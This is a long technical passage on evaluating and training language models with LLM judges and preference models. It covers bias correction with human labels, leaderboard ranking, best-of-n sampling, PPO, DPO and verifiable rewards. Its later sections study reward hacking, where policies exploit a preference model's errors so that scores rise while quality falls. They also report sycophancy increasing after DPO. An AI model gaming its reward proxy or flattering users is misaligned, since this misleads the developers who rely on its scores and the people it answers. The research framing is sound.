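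These are worst cases, but a judge that is weaker than the models it evaluates can come close to them. Suppose the answer key for a set of yes-or-no questions comes from a judge that is right 80% of the time. A second model is right wherever the judge is right and on half of the questions the judge gets wrong, so its true accuracy is 90%. It matches the key 90% of the time, while a perfect model matches it only 80% of the time and the judge matches itself 100% of the time. The ranking is backwards because every correction of the judge's mistakes counts as an error. Dorner and colleagues produced such a reversal on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, by using GPT-4's answers as the key for Claude Sonnet and a series of artificially improved versions of it.

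Researchers often check a judge against a few human labels, report high agreement, and then run their statistical tests on the judge's scores alone. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found in simulations that this produces too many false discoveries. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". One likely reason is that when a judge has little random error, even a small systematic error looks statistically significant. Arawjo also describes a false finding that occurred even though the researchers combined several judges, kept separate validation data and had two people rate a random subset.

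### Correcting the judge with a few human labels

The human labels that researchers use to check a judge can also correct it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many predictions, without assuming anything about how good the predictions are. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) applied it to evaluating models, where the predictions can come from an LLM judge or a preference model.

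Continue the example in which the judge gives a win rate of 60% on 10,000 prompts. On 400 other prompts, drawn at random from the same source, both the judge and people compare the answers. The judge gives the model 61% and people give it 55%, so the judge appears to be 6 points too generous. The corrected estimate is:

60% + (55% − 61%) = 54%

On average over possible samples, this estimate equals the true value however biased the judge is, because the same bias appears in both the 60% and the 61% and cancels when one is subtracted from the other.

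Rearranging the sum as 55% − (61% − 60%) makes the human result the starting point. The judge's win rate is one point higher on the 400 prompts than on the 10,000, which suggests that the 400 happened to suit the model slightly, so the estimate comes down by one point. The judge's results serve only to help correct for chance in the choice of the 400 prompts.

How far to trust that correction depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow people's. *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, for this purpose:

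estimate = human result − λ × (judge on the small sample − judge on the large sample)

With λ at 0, the formula ignores the judge, and with λ at 1 it is the original method, which can do worse than human labels alone if the judge is poor. The best value is:

λ = Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(J))

H and J are the human and judge verdicts on a prompt, each 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and n and N are the sizes of the small and large samples. Suppose the two verdicts match on 80% of the 400 prompts. Given the two win rates, both verdicts are wins on 48% of prompts. The covariance is 0.48 − 0.55 × 0.61, or 0.14, and the variance of the judge's verdicts is 0.24. The best λ is then 0.58, which makes the estimate 54.4%.

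| Method | Estimate | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 prompts | 60.0% | 0.5 points | 59.0–61.0% |
| People alone, 400 prompts | 55.0% | 2.5 points | 50.1–59.9% |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 54.0% | 2.3 points | 49.6–58.4% |
| Combined, λ = 0.58 | 54.4% | 2.0 points | 50.5–58.4% |

Using the judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but that interval is centered on the wrong value. Among the sound methods, the tuned combination is the most precise. Matching its precision with human labels alone would take about 600 labeled prompts, so the judge saves about 200 human labels.

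Real tests have found gains of a similar size. Boyeau and colleagues estimated the accuracy of image classifiers about as precisely as they would have with 50% more human labels. Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, used the method to measure how many of the top four results from a shopping search were relevant. Adding Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts to 30 human annotations cut the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about what 48 human annotations would have achieved alone. Using more than 100 judge-labelled queries for each human-labelled one made almost no further difference. In a working search system, 100 human labels and 8,400 machine verdicts were enough to rank three versions correctly, and a live test with customers confirmed the order. The judge alone couldn't distinguish the three versions because it overrated them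 all.

The method depends on the human-labelled prompts being a random sample of the kind that the judge labels. If people rate only easy prompts, their ratings measure the judge's bias only on easy prompts. Very small samples are also a problem because the same few labels are used to estimate both the bias and the best weight. The software that accompanies Arawjo's paper does not report statistics when there are fewer than 15 human labels.

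When labels are this scarce, a slightly biased estimate may be more accurate. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a judge catches bad answers and how often it wrongly flags good ones, and they restrict both rates to ranges that the human labels make plausible. The restriction makes the resulting estimate vary less, but biases it if the true rates lie outside those ranges. The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods, and by up to about 30% when they analysed the judge's high-confidence and low-confidence verdicts separately.

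### How many human labels a judge can save

A judge can save only a limited number of human labels, however many verdicts it supplies. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge's help multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most 1/(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between human and judge verdicts. In the running example, ρ² is 0.35 and the limit is 1.55, so 400 human labels with unlimited judge verdicts would give an estimate as precise as 620 human labels alone. For right-or-wrong verdicts on randomly chosen prompts, no other unbiased method can exceed this limit.

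The table shows the ceiling for two evenly matched models and a judge that errs equally in both directions.

| Agreement with people | ρ² | Most that 400 human labels can be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0.09 | 440 |
| 70% | 0.16 | 476 |
| 80% | 0.36 | 625 |
| 85% | 0.49 | 784 |
| 90% | 0.64 | 1,111 |

The best judges agree with human preferences about 70% to 80% of the time on the benchmarks described earlier, so by this calculation they can't double the value of human labels. Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 (about 82% agreement here) and too poor to use when it is below 0.2 (about 72%).

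The agreement rate alone can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose that 95% of a model's answers are safe and that the judge labels a random 95% of them safe. The judge agrees with people about 90% of the time and gets the overall rate right, but ρ is zero and it saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues use the same ceiling to derive their main result, about new models that may be better than the judge. If the judge's agreement with the true verdicts is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's score, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

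For example, if a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and the judge's verdicts are also right 900 times, the judge makes as many errors as the model. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong answers but also 100 right ones. Half of its rejections are then mistaken, and combining its verdicts with human labels estimates the model's accuracy as precisely as 1.8 times as many human labels would alone. If the judge instead misses 50 wrong answers and rejects 50 right ones, that figure falls to 1.25 times.

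The condition suits tests with right answers better than preference comparisons. A model with a 55% win rate and a judge with 80% agreement don't meet it, so only the general ceiling applies. Even so, the factor of two mostly held in practice when the theorem's assumptions weren't met. When Dorner and colleagues calculated the ceiling from real verdicts, GPT-4 came close to a factor of two for some of the six models in MT-Bench but never reached it. On MMLU, the leading models of 2024 exceeded that factor only when they judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

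One way to save more is to have judges give probabilities instead of verdicts. This consistently helped on MMLU, though the gain stayed below a factor of two for the strongest models. If a judge makes half as many mistakes as the tested model, the limit on savings rises from a factor of two to four. This could happen where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or where developers have enough data to train a specialised judge. Savings can also be larger for weak models, which companies may still choose because they are cheap.

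### Ranking models when the comparisons aren't random

Public leaderboards are not precise enough. In October 2026, the votes on the maths leaderboard of Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) could only place the top model somewhere between 1st and 29th. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, November 2026) gives this example and describes PP-Rank, a method that adds a judge's predictions to such votes.

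Leaderboards don't choose their comparisons at random. Depending on the votes so far, they may show new models more often or concentrate on closely ranked ones. This can distort a ranking if people's preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the three models tie. If most votes compare A with B, the fitted order is A, C, B, and if most compare B with C, it is B, A, C. Collecting more votes in the same proportions doesn't remove the distortion.

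PP-Rank corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the platform was unlikely to show. A vote on a pair with a 2% chance of appearing counts 50 times, and one on a pair with a 50% chance counts twice, so on average each pair has equal influence. But the heavily weighted votes make the estimate noisy. To reduce this noise, PP-Rank has the judge predict the result of every pair on many prompts that nobody has voted on. The large weights then apply to the difference between each vote and the judge's prediction, which is smaller than the vote itself if the judge is good. Like *PPI++*, PP-Rank reduces the influence of a poor judge, and it can do so separately for each pair of models.

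Sargent and colleagues tested PP-Rank on real answers from ten language models, using 10,000 votes and the averaged scores of ten judges on a further 30,000 prompts. When the platform chose pairs at random and used only the votes, it could identify the best model with confidence in 38% of trials. Concentrating comparisons on the contenders for best model raised this to 52%, and using PP-Rank to add the judges' scores raised it to 74%. In a related experiment, PP-Rank cut the mean squared error of the models' scores by 36%, about as much as collecting 55% more votes would.

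The researchers calculated intervals that should contain the true gap between two models in 90% of trials. With PP-Rank, the intervals contained it in at least 87% of trials for every pair of models, under each of four ways of choosing pairs. Standard prediction-powered inference, which ignores the uneven sampling, was much less reliable. For the worst pair, its intervals contained the true gap in 17% of trials under a rule like the one Arena used in 2025, and in 0% when the platform favoured the top five models.

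The votes in these experiments came from a Skywork preference model instead of people. Each vote went to the answer the model scored higher, or was recorded as a tie if the scores were close. Real voters disagree with one another, so their votes are harder to predict, and the gains from adding a judge may be smaller.

Better precision can also save money, because a platform can show expensive models less often and still rank them as reliably. The researchers simulated four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, and varied how closely the judge's predictions matched the true win probabilities.

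| Correlation of the judge's predictions with the true probabilities | Reduction in cost |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 52.6% |
| 0.95 | 40.7% |
| 0.71 | 14.3% |
| 0.32 | 2.0% |
| 0.00 | 0.2% |

The saving of up to 53% requires a judge that predicts the exact probability of each result, and a moderately good judge saves far less.

Even an excellent judge can't make human votes unnecessary. Sargent and colleagues prove this for a pair of models where one's chance of beating the other is the same on every prompt and is neither 0 nor 1. If the platform's probability of showing that pair falls towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of the win rate can improve at the normal pace, in which a hundred times as many votes cut the error to a tenth. For example, if the probability falls in proportion to one over the square root of the number of votes so far, a hundredfold increase in total votes brings only ten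 times as many votes on that pair, and the error falls only to about a third. The estimate may still reach the true win rate eventually. Only a judge that predicted every individual vote, including those on which people disagree, would avoid this limit, and no judge can do that.

### Why the training proxy can't be the judge

These corrections matter most when developers evaluate a language model with the same preference model used to train it. Training makes the answers that the preference model overrates more common, and the preference model will overrate them again during evaluation.

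Suppose that a policy writes 16 equally good answers to each prompt, and that the preference model's scores differ only through random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring answer will score about 1.77 above the average. The Bradley-Terry formula converts that gap into a predicted win rate of 85%, while people would prefer that answer only half the time. Testing more prompts doesn't remove this bias, because picking the highest score favours answers whose errors raise their scores on every prompt.

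A different preference model would correctly give a win rate of 50% if its errors were unrelated to the first one's. But preference models often learn from the same datasets or start from the same language models. If the errors of the two have a correlation of 0.5, the second still scores the chosen answers 0.88 higher on average, which corresponds to a win rate of 71%. The preference model used for evaluation should therefore have different training data from the one used for labeling and, preferably, a different starting model.

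AlpacaFarm's GPT-4 experiment illustrates the danger of using the same model for training and evaluation. GPT-4 judged policies trained on its own labels, and the results showed no sign of overoptimisation. A public leaderboard can likewise become a training proxy once developers train models to score well with its judge.

Human labels can still be used to measure how much the judge inflates the new policy's scores, but only if people compare that policy's answers. If the judge overrated the old policy's win rate by 6 points and overrates the new policy's by 15, a correction based on labels from before training leaves the new policy's win rate 9 points too high.

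## Using preference models to train language models

The simplest way to get better answers with a preference model is best-of-n sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers to each prompt. This doesn't require training the language model further, but it does require generating and scoring n answers for every prompt.

### How far best-of-n sampling moves the policy

Although the language model stays the same, the distribution of answers that people receive changes. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is:

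KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

To see why, let u be the share of the policy's output that scores below a given answer. If that answer is one of the n draws, it is selected only if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability u^(n−1). Since any of the n draws could be the selected one, best-of-n sampling multiplies the answer's probability by n × u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over selected answers, which is ln n + (n − 1) × (the average of ln u). That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

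The table shows the result for several values of n. The values in the last column hold if scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

| Answers drawn | KL divergence | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 1.03 |
| 16 | 1.84 nats | 1.77 |
| 64 | 3.17 nats | 2.34 |
| 1,024 | 5.93 nats | 3.25 |

Going from 64 answers to 1,024 costs 16 times as much and adds less than one standard deviation to the score.

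The formula assumes that the policy never gives the same answer twice. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) compares it with the exact KL divergence and includes examples where the exact divergence levels off as n grows. For instance, if a policy has only ten possible answers, all equally likely, the divergence can't exceed ln 10, or 2.3 nats. When answers are long, repeats are rare and the formula is nearly exact.

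### Fine-tuning on the winners

Developers can do the extra sampling during training instead of every time someone uses the model. They draw several answers to each training prompt, keep the one the preference model scores highest, and train the language model to imitate it as if a person had written it. The newly trained model tends to give better answers on the first attempt, and developers can repeat the process with it. In AlpacaFarm, this method helped less than either best-of-1,024 sampling or reinforcement learning.

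The same method works with other ways of selecting answers. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), Nvidia had DeepSeek-V4-Pro solve 95,164 maths problems, some several times. Another language model compared the solutions with reference answers, and Nvidia kept the 545,431 that it judged correct. Because these solutions came from another developer's model, Nvidia's own model could learn methods from them that it rarely used.

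Training a policy to imitate only the answers that the preference model scores highest is as stable as ordinary fine-tuning, but the policy doesn't learn what was wrong with the lower-scoring answers.

### Reinforcement learning with PPO

Reinforcement learning uses bad answers as well as good ones. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy answers a batch of prompts and the preference model scores each complete answer. A value function estimates the expected score, and the advantage is the actual score minus this estimate. PPO makes the tokens of an answer more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

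PPO usually makes several updates from one batch, and too large a change could ruin the policy. It therefore stops rewarding a change in a token's probability once that probability has moved by a set proportion, commonly 20%. If a token in a good answer had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote it, PPO gives no further credit for raising it above 0.12 until the next batch. This limits how much the policy changes with each batch, but small changes can still add up to a large one over many batches.

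InstructGPT's objective limits the total distance with a KL penalty. Training maximises:

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))] + γ × average of ln π(z)

In the first average, x is a prompt, y is the policy's answer and r(x, y) is the preference model's score. π(y|x) is the answer's probability under the policy being trained, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the imitation-trained starting policy. In the second average, z is text from GPT-3's pretraining data. The weights β and γ set the strength of the KL penalty and the pretraining term.

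Suppose an answer scores 2 and the policy is now 20 times as likely to give it as the starting policy was. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3 and the net reward is 1.7. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at each token but the score only at the end of the answer. They trained on 31,000 customer prompts with no human labels.

Without the pretraining term, reinforcement learning made the models worse at some public tests, including reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. The team greatly reduced these declines by mixing in updates that made the original training text more probable, with little change in labellers' preferences.

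Labellers preferred answers from InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from GPT-3 with 175 billion. The largest InstructGPT model's 85% win rate against GPT-3 came partly from imitating human-written answers. InstructGPT's 73% win rate against a 175-billion-parameter model trained only by imitation is a better measure of what the preference model added. Labellers who had produced no training data showed similar preferences.

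InstructGPT also made up information less often than GPT-3 (21% of the time versus 41%) on tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text. It did no better than GPT-3 on two tests of social bias, and it still sometimes answered questions as if their false premises were true.

Many later systems use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which needs no value function. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia used groups of eight for Nemotron-Cascade and divided this difference by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (2025) omits the division because dividing gives extra weight to prompts that are almost always too easy or too hard. Both teams also dropped the KL penalty. The Olmo team reports that this didn't cause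 overoptimisation or make training unstable, but most of its rewards came from correctness checks, which are harder to exploit than a preference model.

### The best possible policy

Without the pretraining term, training maximises the average of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's answers to each prompt. As Ziegler and colleagues showed, the best possible policy is:

π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

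Z is the sum of π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, which makes the new probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels π₀ and leaves:

objective = β ln Z − β × KL(π, π*)

The term β ln Z does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

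Suppose that a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Average score | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | | |
| Starting probability | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Best policy, β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 nats |
| Best policy, β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 nats |

With β at 1, C's starting probability of 0.2 becomes 0.2 × e², or 1.48. The corresponding values for A and B are 0.5 and 0.82. The three sum to 2.79, so C's new probability is 1.48 / 2.79, or 0.53. Halving β moves most of the remaining probability to C, but the best policy still gives the other answers some of the time.

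Nobody can calculate Z for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. PPO instead approaches the best policy by trial and error.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids Z by using the formula in reverse. In their paper *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the rearranged version above, which recovers an answer's score from the best policy:

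r(y) = β ln(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β ln Z

In the example with β at 1, the logarithms for A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are the original scores, 0, 1 and 2, each minus ln Z, which is 1.03. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so ln Z cancels because it is the same for every answer to a prompt.

A policy can therefore act as its own preference model. Its score for an answer is β times the logarithm of how much more probable that answer has become since the start of training. Putting these scores into the usual loss for a preference model gives the DPO loss for one pair:

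loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)) − β ln(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

At the start of training, the policy equals the starting policy, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. To predict a human choice with 73% confidence when β is 0.1, the policy must raise the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one by a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. Because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, this requires raising the probability of each token in a 200-token preferred answer by only about 5%.

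In DPO, as in training a preference model, a pair of answers has more influence when the current scores rank them in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could degenerate without this weighting. DPO needs no value function and generates no answers during training. If the comparisons involve another model's answers, the team recommends first training the language model to imitate the preferred answers, so that it starts closer to the source of the data.

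The paper proves that this way of writing the scores can represent any preference model that fits the Bradley-Terry formula, apart from a per-prompt constant that makes no difference. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat existing methods, including PPO, on sentiment, summaries and single-turn dialogue.

### Reasons to keep a separate preference model

The proof covers what DPO can represent, not how well it learns from a limited set of comparisons. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, and the policy may later write answers unlike any in that set. A separate preference model can score these new answers. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, gives this as its reason for using reinforcement learning instead of DPO. The advantage lasts only as long as the preference model scores the new answers accurately.

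A separate preference model can also be much larger than the policy. With DPO, the policy has to learn people's preferences using only its own parameters. Wang and colleagues trained policies with 8 and 14 billion parameters using a 72-billion-parameter preference model, the size that had worked best in their comparison.

Developers can combine the two methods by having a preference model choose the pairs for DPO. DPO still needs good judgements of the answers, because the results of Frick and colleagues' Chatbot Arena experiment depended on which preference model had chosen the pairs. None of this evidence comes from a controlled comparison of DPO and reinforcement learning, which would have to use the same preference data for both methods and tune them equally carefully.

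*Olmo 3* trains its reasoning models with DPO, using neither human comparisons nor a preference model. For each of 200,000 prompts, the preferred answer comes from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and the rejected one from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, on the assumption that the larger model's answer is usually better. This training improved the policy, whereas training it only to imitate the larger model's answers made it worse. Reinforcement learning also brought larger gains after DPO than without it.

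Such pairs can also teach unwanted differences between the two models. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that one Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled after DPO, and that pairs chosen by an LLM judge led to a lower rate than pairs chosen by model size.

### Tasks with verifiable rewards

Many training tasks no longer need a preference model because they use verifiable rewards, which come from checks such as comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running a program's tests. In *Olmo 3*, about four-fifths of the 104,869 reinforcement learning prompts for reasoning models are maths problems, coding problems or requests with precise instructions, all of which software can check. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) extends such checks to tracking objects in videos and answering questions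 about charts.

*What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making a task verifiable wherever possible. A program gives the same answer the same score every time and usually costs little to run. It is also harder to exploit than a preference model, and developers know exactly what they are rewarding. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline in which all reinforcement learning prompts have programmatic checks, so the team avoided using a preference model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal".

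Checks can also be slow. Wang and colleagues needed 1,172 seconds, nearly 20 minutes, to test the code from one batch of training answers, and 416 seconds once they ran the tests asynchronously. Some supposedly verifiable tasks also depend on a language model. In Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning training, DeepSeek-V4-Flash checks whether maths and science answers match the reference, since the same answer can be written in many ways.

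A check may also cover only part of what people want. If the request is for a summary of under 300 words, a word counter gives full marks to any short text, however bad. Wang and colleagues saw chat quality fall when they used such rules alone. For their dedicated reasoning models they therefore added the preference model's score to the reward, but only for answers that met the stated requirements:

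reward = 1 + σ(s) if the answer passes, and 0 if it fails

Here s is the number of standard deviations by which the answer's preference score exceeds its group's average. An answer that passes gets a reward of 1.73 if it is one standard deviation above average and 1.27 if it is one below, but good style can never make up for breaking an instruction.

Open-ended requests remain the hardest to verify. About 57% of InstructGPT users' prompts were for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% were for classification or question answering. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how rubrics have made it possible to use reinforcement learning on open-ended tasks, but with a reward that depends heavily on an LLM judge.

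### Where preference models remain in 2026

Other recent technical reports that show ways of scoring open-ended answers include Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), and DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

| Pipeline | Published | What scores open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Cascade (Wang and colleagues) | December 2025 | Ordinary preference model, 72B |
| *Olmo 3* | December 2025 | General LLM judge, 32B, after DPO |
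| *Nemotron-Cascade 2* | March 2026 | Generative reward model, 235B |
| *Nemotron 3 Super* | April 2026 | RLHF in a separate final stage |
| *Mellum2 Technical Report* | May 2026 | Nothing, as every task has a check |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | June 2026 | The policy itself, guided by rubrics |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | June 2026 | Generative reward model built from Ultra |
| *Rufus-Air* | September 2026 | Ordinary preference model from Skywork, 8B |
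| *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* | October 2026 | More efficient version of Ultra's generative reward model |

The table shows that preference models are still used for chat and general helpfulness, and that many now write an assessment before scoring. It can't show how common each choice is, because five of the nine entries come from Nvidia.

Developers disagree about when in training to use preference models. Wang and colleagues put RLHF before all the verifiable tasks, *Nemotron 3 Super* puts it after them, and *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* trains on both at once, sending each answer to the appropriate checker or preference model. Wang and colleagues had tried training on maths and code first, but found that starting with RLHF gave better results in fewer steps. The table follows their 8-billion-parameter reasoning model through the stages.

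| Test | After imitation | After RLHF | After instruction training | After maths | After code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (ArenaHard) | 71.7 | 89.9 | 86.3 | 84.0 | 85.4 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 66.3 | 45.5 | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.1 |
| Maths (AIME 2025) | 71.6 | 75.1 | 72.3 | 80.2 | 81.8 |
| Code (LiveCodeBench v6) | 56.7 | 67.3 | 65.9 | 68.1 | 71.0 |

The team removed maths and code prompts from RLHF because the preference model scored them less reliably than a program could, but RLHF still improved performance on both subjects. Leaving the maths prompts in had lowered the AIME result by 2%. The team attributes the improvement to shorter, less repetitive reasoning, which let the language model finish more problems within its length limit. The preference model normally received only the final answer, but if the language model reached that limit before finishing its reasoning,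 the preference model received the unfinished text and usually gave it a low score.

RLHF also made the model much worse at following precise instructions. The preference model rewarded qualities that people generally like, which can conflict with strict requirements about format or length. Training with rule-based checks made the model better at following precise instructions than it had been before RLHF, but slightly reduced its chat quality.

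Long training on mostly verifiable tasks can reduce chat quality more seriously. In *Olmo 3*, the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model had a length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval of 69.1% after imitation and 78.6% after DPO. Reinforcement learning lowered it to 74.2%, and tripling the training steps lowered it further to 69.1%. The longer run raised accuracy on a maths competition from 72.5% to 78.1% and on a test of following precise instructions from 47.6% to 68.1%. About a fifth of the prompts were general chat scored by an LLM judge, but this wasn't enough to preserve the gain from DPO on AlpacaEval.

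Nvidia has kept making its preference models stronger. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, as policies become more capable, they are more likely to exploit a preference model's weaknesses, especially if it is smaller than they are. Generative reward models reduced the problem but didn't solve it, so Nvidia trained one from Ultra itself. This model can judge answers by principles that developers supply. Nvidia could therefore correct weaknesses in the policy's chat behaviour between rounds of RLHF without retraining the preference model.

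Judging this way takes a lot of computation. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* compares every pair of answers to a prompt, which means 120 comparisons for a group of 16 answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares each answer with a fixed one from Google's Gemma 4, so the same group needs only 16 comparisons. It also penalises its generative reward model for reasoning at length.

Nemotron 3.5 Super learns from a preference model partly through a teacher model. Nvidia trains separate specialists in areas such as reasoning, agentic work and chat, and trains the chat specialist mainly with RLHF. The final model then answers prompts from each area, and the specialist for that area computes the probability it would have assigned to each token in the answer. Training raises the probability of tokens that the specialist considers more likely than the final model does, and lowers the probability of the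 rest. The chat specialist is the teacher for 20% of the prompts in the first stage of this process and 30% in the second.

*Rufus-Air* uses an existing Skywork preference model and collects no new human labels. The results still depended on the choice of prompts. With prompts from HelpSteer3, which the preference model did not score reliably, the reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.

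DeepSeek has moved furthest from the original design. *DeepSeek-V4* uses no preference model that outputs only a number. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself judges the answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek reports that this makes the scores robust and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. The judge becomes more capable as the policy does, which avoids the mismatch that Nvidia describes. But a policy that doesn't know a fact is also unlikely to notice when its answer gets that fact wrong.

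## What happens when a model is optimised too hard against the proxy

Best-of-n sampling and training both favour answers with high scores. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the preference model has overrated it. The harder developers optimise for high scores, the more these methods favour overrated answers. Eventually, scores keep rising while true quality stalls or falls. This is overoptimisation, which many researchers call reward hacking. It is a case of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..."

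### Selecting for scores selects for errors

Suppose a preference model scores five answers to a prompt, and each score is the answer's true quality plus an error. The errors average zero.

| Answer | True quality | Error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | −0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| E | −1.1 | −0.8 | −1.9 |

Answer B has the highest score, so it is the one people receive. Its score is 1.7 above the average, but its actual quality is only 0.6 above the average, because B's score is the most inflated of the five. The scoring errors cancel out only when all five answers are averaged.

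Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a rule for this effect. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed, true quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. The real share of any gain in score is the variance of quality divided by the variance of the score, which is half when quality and error vary equally. With a standard deviation of 1 for each, the highest-scoring of 16 answers is above average by 2.50 in score and 1.25 in quality, and the highest-scoring of 1,024 by 4.59 and 2.30.

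Noise of this kind therefore explains disappointing gains, but not answers that get worse. A decline needs another kind of error, such as a rare but very large one. Suppose a preference model scores every answer perfectly, except for one in a thousand that is of average quality but gets an enormous score. The highest-scoring of 16 answers is on average 1.74 standard deviations better than the mean, and the highest-scoring of 64 is 2.20 better. With 1,024 answers, there is a 64% chance that an overrated answer is among them and scores highest, so the average gain drops to 1.17.

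Training can cause large errors in the preference model's scores by moving the policy's answers away from those the preference model learned from. A pattern that held for those answers, such as longer ones being better, may fail for answers longer than any of them. Gao and colleagues expected this to be the main cause of the declines they measured.

### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality throughout training would take a great many human comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter preference model in place of people and treated its scores as the gold reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth of them for testing, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy and measured the results with the gold model.

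The gold reward rose at first, reached a peak and then fell, while the proxy's score kept climbing. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and R for the gain in gold reward. Two simple curves fitted the results:

best-of-n sampling: R = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b × ln d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both depend on the method and the proxy. The team chose the best-of-n curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per prompt, or about 6 nats. The curve then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 answers, or about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right at the start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

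The curves imply that optimising far enough past the peak leaves the policy worse than the one it started from. For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance, or four times the peak's KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), and the gain falls to zero at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

Larger proxies had a smaller b with both methods. In reinforcement learning, a was about the same for every size, so the benefit of a larger proxy came entirely from reducing overoptimisation. For example, if a is 1, lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the best achievable gain from 1.36 to 1.79 and moves the peak from 7 to 20 nats.

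More data also helped, but less predictably. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely outperformed chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved gold reward substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once did not improve it.

Policy size had surprisingly little effect on over-optimisation. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better and gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both reached their peak gold reward at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy score and gold reward was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more in this experiment. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and warn that their curves may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate a preference model.

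The experiment also does not capture mistakes in human judgement. If people preferred convincing falsehoods, a proxy that copied them perfectly would show no overoptimisation by this measure. The gold model and its proxies were also built alike, so they may have shared errors that people would have noticed. In AlpacaFarm, though, policies trained on human labels showed the same rise and fall.

### Why distance appears as a square root

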